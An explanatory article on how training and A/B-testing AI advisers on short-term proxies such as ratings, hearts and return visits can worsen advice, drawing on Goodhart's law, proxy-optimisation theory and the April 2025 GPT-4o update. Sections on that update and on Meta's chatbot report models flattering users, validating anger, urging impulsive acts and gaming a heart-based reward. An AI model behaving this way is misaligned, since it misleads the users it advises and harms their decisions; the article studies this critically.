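# Short-term metrics and long-term outcomes in AI systems that give advice

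## What does it mean to optimise an AI adviser for short-term results?

Advisory AI is any AI system that makes recommendations that a person or an organisation then acts on. Examples include a chatbot that suggests how to pay down a debt, a shopping assistant that picks out a television, and software that ranks videos for a viewer. General-purpose chatbots now give advice on a large scale. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes people who come to ChatGPT "to decide what to do next", such as which product to buy.

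Optimising an AI adviser for short-term results means shaping its behaviour by proxy metrics, which are quantities that can be measured soon and used in place of the outcome that matters. Examples are clicks, ratings, sales and return visits within the week. The company that deploys an adviser, its operator, chooses what to optimise it for. Ideally it would choose a target outcome, the later result that someone cares about. It matters whose result this is, because the operator may want yearly profit while the user wants a smaller debt or a treated illness. Operators use proxy metrics because either kind of result can take months to show.

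### Where the short-term signal enters

A proxy metric can shape an adviser while engineers train the model and when the operator decides which trained version to launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers give the model a prompt, score its response, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

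Many of these scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Nobody can pay for a human verdict on every response that training generates, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use a standard formula for this in their work on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ in a conversation $x$, and the fitting procedure minimises

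$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response's score climbs above the rejected one's. Nothing in the formula refers to events after the rating. If raters like a confident investment tip better than a cautious one, the confident tip scores higher, whatever the investment goes on to do.

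Customers' behaviour can also supply the scores. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes of a reply, and used those predictions to help select training examples. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used click-through rate, the share of viewings that end in a click, to train a model that writes advertisements. They describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are the true goal but so rare that the purchase rate is a much noisier measure. The method would transfer easily from chat characters and advertising copy to advice, and Jiang and colleagues suggest it for e-commerce and customer support.

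The launch decision usually depends on an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the version itself. OpenAI's tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues ran each of their tests for seven days, and seven of the eight versions they tested after the public launch raised engagement. A short-term signal can lead to a model's release even if the model was not trained on one. Good A/B results helped persuade OpenAI to launch a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the update flattered users.

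*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on the Meta AI chatbot that used the same proxy metric in training and in evaluation. The metric was the heart that users can give a response, which about one response in a thousand gets. The researchers fitted a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the heaviest weight collected 28% more hearts than the version with none, or roughly 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, sometimes on every turn. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so farewells had received hearts in the training data.

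Han and colleagues propose using the same reward model to help decide whether to release new versions, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that live tests later recorded. This very strong correlation shows only that the reward model can predict hearts. The model was poor at separating factual responses from false ones. The evidence that hearts reflect anything longer-lasting is a correlation with retention, or whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active between days 8 and 14.

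Operators may optimise for short-term metrics even when they care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, and that ordinary experiments, which last from three days to three months, end too soon to capture them. Their standard problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict the number of daily users six months later, and they think chatbots may pose a similar problem. These companies use proxy metrics to forecast business results. The forecasts can be wrong, and even an accurate one can predict a business result that does the user no good.

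### Two plans

Suppose an operator can advise its customers in two ways. Plan A, which pushes expensive products, earns 50 per customer at once, and 60% of customers stay. Plan B earns 30 at once, and 90% stay. Each customer who stays brings in another 200 over the year. (The figures are invented.) Yearly profit per original customer is the first payment plus 200 times the share who stay.

| | First week | Customers who stay | Rest of the year | Whole year |
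|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 30 | 90% | 180 | 210 |
| Plan A, customers notice they are worse off | 50 | 60% | 120 | 170 |
| Plan A, customers never notice | 50 | 90% | 180 | 230 |

An A/B test that stops after the first week shows plan A ahead, 50 to 30. If customers notice that plan A serves them badly, many leave, and over the year plan B is ahead, 210 to 170. An operator that launched plan A because of the first-week result has then made a mistake by its own standards.

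Now suppose that plan A leaves customers just as badly off, but they never find out. As many of them stay as under plan B, and plan A also makes more yearly profit, 230 compared with 210. The operator has made no mistake by its own standards, even though the customers are worse off.

Delay and diverging interests are separate problems. Delay means that the signal comes too early to reflect the outcome the operator wants, while diverging interests means that the operator and the user want different outcomes. Longer measurement can fix delay, and operators have strong commercial reasons to pay for it, but it doesn't fix diverging interests. If customers never notice the harm, a flawless experiment lasting one year, or even ten, would still lead the operator to plan A, with more confidence than the first-week test could offer.

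This can happen even if some customers notice the harm. Plan A starts 20 ahead, and each percentage point of retention is worth 2 over the year, so plan B overtakes it only if it keeps at least ten percentage points more of its customers. In the table, 30 of every 100 customers leave plan A because they notice the harm. If more than 20 of those 30 didn't notice it, plan A would be more profitable.

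The yearly figure protects users only so far as they notice bad advice and leave because of it. For a lot of everyday advice, they do. A user who gets a bad recipe finds out the same evening, so the operator's and user's interests are nearly the same. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) generalises from cases like this. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It tells users "Our goals are aligned with yours", because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing. That may well be true, but using subscriptions as a metric assumes the converse, that people who keep subscribing have been helped. The customers who never notice plan A's harm are a counterexample. OpenAI also promises to better measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether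 someone liked an answer in the moment. This is a sensible response to delay. Whether it also addresses differences between the operator's and users' interests depends on what OpenAI counts as usefulness, since return visits and subscriptions are the operator's outcomes.

The assumption that customers never notice roughly holds for what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer can hardly judge even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, and much expert advice is also a credence good. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran market games for such goods with real stakes. Each consumer had a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both and a cheap one solved only the small problem, so an expert could profit by skimping on the treatment or overcharging for it. Language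 models in the expert's role earned substantially more than human experts did, at the consumers' expense.

Erlei's games lasted a single round, so delayed results cannot explain what the consumers lost. Repeat business might have restrained the experts, but only over failures that consumers could detect. In some games, human experts could choose an objective for a language model and let it make their decisions. The two most popular objectives by far were self-interest and the efficiency of the market as a whole. Efficiency rose sharply when consumers could see which objective an expert had chosen, because experts whose objectives took others' interests into account won the customers, but this gain disappeared when the choice was hidden.

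### Why advice is a hard case

A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a user can check a translation against the original. Advice has no comparable check at the moment of delivery, because its value depends on what the person then does with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write this into their definition of the user's utility. If the conversation ends at time $k$, then

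$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, $r$ here measures how good that is for the user, and $\gamma$ discounts later results. The sum starts only when the conversation is over. A rating at that moment can therefore be no more than a forecast. A shopper who awards five stars before the television arrives is guessing that it will suit, and the assistant supplied much of the material for the guess.

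Users are often poor judges even of the advice in front of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the patient might have and where to seek help. When given the full scenarios directly, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old models, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that relied mostly on web searches and their own knowledge. Some left out important symptoms, but users were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the 34.0% of those the models had mentioned. Newer models probably ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, but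 users who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones still cannot give ratings that distinguish them.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. By then, their well-being was no better than the control group's. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation, so a same-day measurement would have made the advice look slightly harmful, although it made no lasting difference to well-being. The researchers learned this from follow-up questionnaires. A chatbot's ordinary logs include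 ratings and return visits, but they don't show whether users followed the advice or how they felt weeks later, even if the operator keeps many months of them.

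## Why can better scores today lead to worse advice?

A user's rating at the end of a conversation may be a poor forecast of how the advice will turn out, but it can still be useful if well-rated advice turns out well more often than badly rated advice. However, optimising for a measure, for example by choosing the best-rated version of a system, tends to weaken the measure's link with the goal. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

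In 1902 the colonial government of Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail to reduce the number of rats, and some residents began to breed rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with this case but argues that proxies can fail without anyone cheating. John, Caldwell and colleagues expect pressure towards failure wherever something rewards or selects on the proxy and the proxy can be raised without serving the goal. Both conditions hold for AI advisers. Training and A/B tests reward and select on the proxy, and there are many ways to please users without helping them. For example, an adviser can give users false hopes of how its advice will turn out, and Meta's chatbot collected more hearts partly by writing "bye".

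### What the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a measure that covers only part of what people value. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the system changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

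They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

The paper's example is a platform that ranks content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the proxy. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

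To see where the early gains come from, suppose an adviser divides one unit of effort between making advice immediately appealing, $a$, and making it fit the user's later needs, $b$, so that $a + b = 1$. The true value of the advice is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, but the proxy is only $\sqrt{a}$.

| Effort on appeal ($a$) | Effort on later fit ($b$) | Proxy | True value |
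|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, appeal is low, so a little more of it adds three times as much value as the matching loss of fit removes. At $a = 0.5$ the two effects cancel out, and beyond that the loss is larger. An operator that checked the true value at $a = 0.1$ and again at $a = 0.5$ would find that the score and the value had risen together. This would be good evidence that the proxy had worked so far, but not that further optimisation was safe. Most of the fall in value comes at the very end, where the last 0.05 increase in the score reduces value by 0.26.

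### When does optimisation leave people worse off than before?

An attribute's floor may be tolerable, so driving the attribute down to it isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, about how much utility people can lose. It requires a condition called compactness, which holds if, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Under this condition, for any level $u$, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least some incomplete proxies.

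In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low. Neth imagines a world whose value is $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. Neither can go below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to a value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, a value of 6, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each, a value of 4, and compactness holds in both cases.

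The second theorem's assumption is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, and there may well be a limit to how bad a recommendation can be. In the case of appeal and fit, value can never fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet full optimisation still does harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot achieve the best result, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires some omitted attribute to be above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

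The adviser that starts at $a = 0.1$ meets the stricter condition, because its advice is worth 1.26 and no advice with zero effort on fit is worth more than 1.00. If it had instead started with 0.1 on appeal, 0.2 on fit and the remaining effort wasted, its advice would have been worth only 0.76, and even putting all its effort into appeal would have been an improvement. Optimising for what is measured therefore risks a greater loss when an adviser is already good at things that nobody measures.

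These results assume that the proxy stays fixed, that optimisation continues to the limit, and that there is a real trade-off, so that resources taken from one attribute can always raise another. The last assumption seems reasonable for the length of an answer or the space on a screen, but less so for knowledge. An AI system that knows more about televisions can give advice that is both more pleasing and more suitable, and technical progress of this kind loosens a constraint that the theoretical model holds fixed. Finally, the results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth stresses that they don't show how soon the harm arrives. An operator that makes a few modest adjustments may never cause that harm.

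### Choosing the winner

Selection alone can also make scores misleading, even if nobody deliberately trades one attribute for another. Selection occurs when an operator tests many versions of an adviser and launches the top scorer, or when a training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. A score combines true worth with some error, and the top scorer is likely to be one whose error raised its score.

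*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the best score tends to be overrated even if each estimate is right on average. If three versions of an adviser all have a true worth of 0, and each is tested with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, the winner's average score is 0.85. With thirty such versions it would be about 2. The overstatement shrinks as real differences grow. It is 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's figures from a 2007 correction to the paper. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes the same bias in companies' A/B tests, where it is worst for noisy tests of small improvements.

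*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overstating the winner's score from regret, the value lost by not launching the version that is truly best. When all three versions are equally good, the winner's score is 0.85 too high, but the regret is zero. Random error of this sort leads operators to expect too much from a launch, which they can correct by adjusting high estimates downwards, but it doesn't explain why the advice would get worse.

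Whether selecting for higher scores backfires depends on the kind of error in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is true worth and $\xi$ is the error. If both are normally distributed and independent, picking only the very highest scorers still raises average worth. But if true worth has an upper limit and the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, stricter selection raises average worth at first and then lowers it, until choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random. This happens because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which are as likely to fall on a bad candidate as on a good one. With such errors, even a correlation of 0.99 between score and worth can be too weak to justify selecting more strictly than the top 14%.

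Selecting by score does worse than chance if the largest scoring errors fall on the worst candidates. This can realistically happen with advice, since flattery and false confidence can raise an answer's rating while lowering its quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The good answer scores higher than the mediocre one, so the score looks informative. But the bad answer has a feature that the score wrongly rewards, and it scores highest of all. If a system draws several answers and shows the user the one that scores highest, the user will see the bad answer whenever it is among them.

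| Answers drawn | Chance that the user gets the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting from four draws mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. A hundred draws will probably include a bad answer, which is selected whenever it appears. The average score still rises with each row of the table.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language model responses against an imperfect reward model, then judged them with a stronger one that stood in for true quality. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the stronger model's scores. This happened both when they trained a model and when they picked the best of many samples. A larger A/B test would not solve the problem. It would reduce random error, but if flattery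 pleases the first thousand users, it will probably please the next million too.

### Changes too slow for a test

An operator could try to push the score up until the true value starts to fall, and then stop. Neth thinks this rule is plausible, but it requires the operator to know which way the true value is moving, and the effects of optimisation may be delayed.

The case of appeal and fit shows how much harm a delay can do. Suppose the operator starts at $a = 0.1$ and shifts another 0.1 of effort to appeal each month, but learns what each month's advice was worth only three months later. Value peaks in month 4 and slips from 1.414 to 1.407 in month 5. The operator learns of this drop in month 8, when $a$ has reached 0.9 and value has fallen back to its starting level. With a six-month delay, the operator would learn of the drop in month 11, two months after value had fallen to 1.00.

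Several things that matter in advice change too slowly for a short test to detect. For example, an unpaid debt of 1,000 at 2% interest a month grows by about 5 in the first week and by 268 over a year, so advice to put off repayment looks almost harmless in a seven-day test. Shortcuts in code can also make later work harder, which programmers call technical debt. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Development sped up, but the gain vanished after two months, while the code became 25% more complex. The added complexity probably explains only part of the lost gain, since by the paper's estimate complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel it.

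Habits also take time to form. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on health habits such as eating well and flossing. In the two studies that reported a median, the time to form a habit was 59 and 66 days, and individuals took from 4 to 335 days. Consulting a chatbot may become a habit faster than flossing does, but a one- or two-week test would still miss much of the process.

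Trust changes only as results come in, so someone who buys a television every eight years gets few chances to revise their opinion of the assistant that recommended it. A chatbot's appeal can also change gradually. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with chatbots that varied in how relationship-seeking their style was. Over the whole month, participants found the relationship-seeking style more engaging, but its ratings fell by 0.17 percentage points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding style rose by 0.19. This shift is too small to detect in one conversation, but over thirty it would narrow the gap by about 11 points. Google found a similar gradual change in how readily people click on advertisements.

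The evidence on skill is mixed. In a field experiment in high-school mathematics, students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better during practice but worse once they no longer had it. A version with guardrails designed for learning largely avoided this harm, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. An operator that judged the unrestricted tutor by practice results would have wrongly concluded that it improved students' skills.

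Doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies may also lose skill, but the studies disagree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such software. The experienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% after losing access to it, and chance could easily explain the difference.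 The trial could not rule out a moderate loss of skill, but it gives good reason to doubt that the Polish figure is typical.

Slow changes in users also make it more dangerous to pick the system with the highest test score, because a short test misses those changes for every candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has already shown, an effect the test underestimated. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test scores correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest test score had only 986. The gap is this large in large part because their formula gives an enormous bonus for matching the user's taste almost exactly. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling.

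### The case for proxies

Operators can't give up proxies because, as John and colleagues point out, anyone pursuing a complex goal has to work with signals they can observe and can't foresee every consequence of an action. An operator with forty candidate versions also has to rank them somehow, and a consistent ranking amounts to a score, even if nobody writes it down. John and colleagues add that pressure on a proxy doesn't always end in failure, because other forces can limit it. A company that loses customers when its advice goes wrong has a reason to fix its metrics, at least for the harm that customers notice.

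Even a flawed proxy can be worth using. Neth compares the cost of finding and pursuing the true goal with the loss from maximising the proxy. For the adviser dividing its effort between appeal and fit, that loss is 1.41 minus 1.00, or 0.41, so the operator does better to maximise the proxy if tracking later fit would cost more than 0.41. If the operator happens to stop at $a = 0.5$, using the proxy causes no loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where an imperfect objective yields valuable results if the designer limits the system's capabilities by the right amount.

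The form of the proxy matters too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. But the proxy in the proof is contrived, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that meet a strong enough standard will probably be well aligned.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer picks the attributes that currently matter most and lets the system improve them for a while. They prove that each round raises utility, provided that the system doesn't waste resources or move too far between updates. Neth objects that the designer would need to measure every attribute and its current importance, and that people use proxies because they can't. Operators could use a rougher method, such as interviewing customers months after a recommendation and adjusting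 the score if the advice has served them badly. The limit on how far the system can move between updates would still apply. If it takes six months to learn how well advice fits customers later on, the operator can safely raise the score only as far as six-month-old evidence allows.

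## What happened when chatbots were tuned on users' immediate approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI launched and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them rather than what was true or useful. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, and some of its employees later gave reporters a fuller one.

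### OpenAI's account

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

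One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weighting can have a large effect, because training favours whichever answer has the higher total score. Suppose that a frank answer about a user's business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (The figures are invented.)

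| | Primary signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank answer scores higher overall as long as ratings count for less than a third of the total. Above a third, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

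The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of its maths, coding, conversation and personality mostly gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discourage it.

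OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

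OpenAI wrote in its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

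Short-term feedback is only part of the explanation. Testers sensed a problem before the launch, and OpenAI recognised it two days after the rollout, so the harm did not take months to appear. OpenAI chose the wrong measure by asking whether users liked the answers, since many people like flattery. A longer test or a measure of long-term satisfaction would have helped only if users tired of being flattered. The promise to let staff block a launch on their own judgement, even when the metrics support it, is a better response.

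### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, engineers built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

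OpenAI's account leaves out the detail about daily return, which matters because OpenAI has since presented return visits as a sign that ChatGPT really helps people. Returning the next day is a slower signal than a thumbs-up, but the sycophantic version apparently did better on both.

The accounts also differ over what the testers noticed. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of the team said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the company meant only that the formal test reports did not mention it. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about sycophancy.

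OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. Each update combines many changes, so an operator that undoes an update to remove a bad trait may lose good traits too.

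The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes such crises, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. HH can't explain most of the cases either, because it was in general use for less than a week. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate also doesn't show how often ChatGPT causes these conditions, because people who have them for other reasons use chatbots too.

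GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition from rivals. Four employees said that he wrote that the safer version was failing to connect with users and linked to a memo of goals. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

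The memo shows that use was still a target six months after the failed update. It doesn't show that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery, because a company can meet such a target in harmless ways, such as making its product faster. Turley said on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, which was controversial inside the company at the time. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, confirmed that OpenAI still looks at whether users return. By late 2025 OpenAI was also searching conversations for signs of suicidal intent and estimating how many users were in distress or strongly attached to the chatbot. These newer measures are closer to users' own outcomes, but they pick up severe cases and would miss someone who got bad advice about a job. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the employees' accounts cover what the company has measured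 since.

### Do people approve of advice that misleads them?

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't isolate the effect of an approval signal. Approval can make advice worse only if people rate bad advice higher and training then picks up that pattern. Experiments can examine these two steps separately.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They gave the models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of what someone had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than humans did. The requests and descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, chosen because other readers had judged the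 author to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of these posts. The survey shows that sycophancy was widespread but does not show what caused it.

The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most readers would have blamed them, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial chatbots did. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

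| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

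An operator that ran any of these experiments as an A/B test would launch the sycophantic version, because people rated it higher and expected to use it again. But they also became less willing to repair the relationship they had asked about. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

Participants could not easily have corrected their ratings for flattery, because they did not recognise it. They called flattering and non-flattering AIs objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" but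 suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

These results are causal, but they cover only approval and intentions straight after one exchange. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised or whether their relationships suffered. The experiments also had no neutral version for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and so justified in becoming more sure of it. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, and they produced larger effects.

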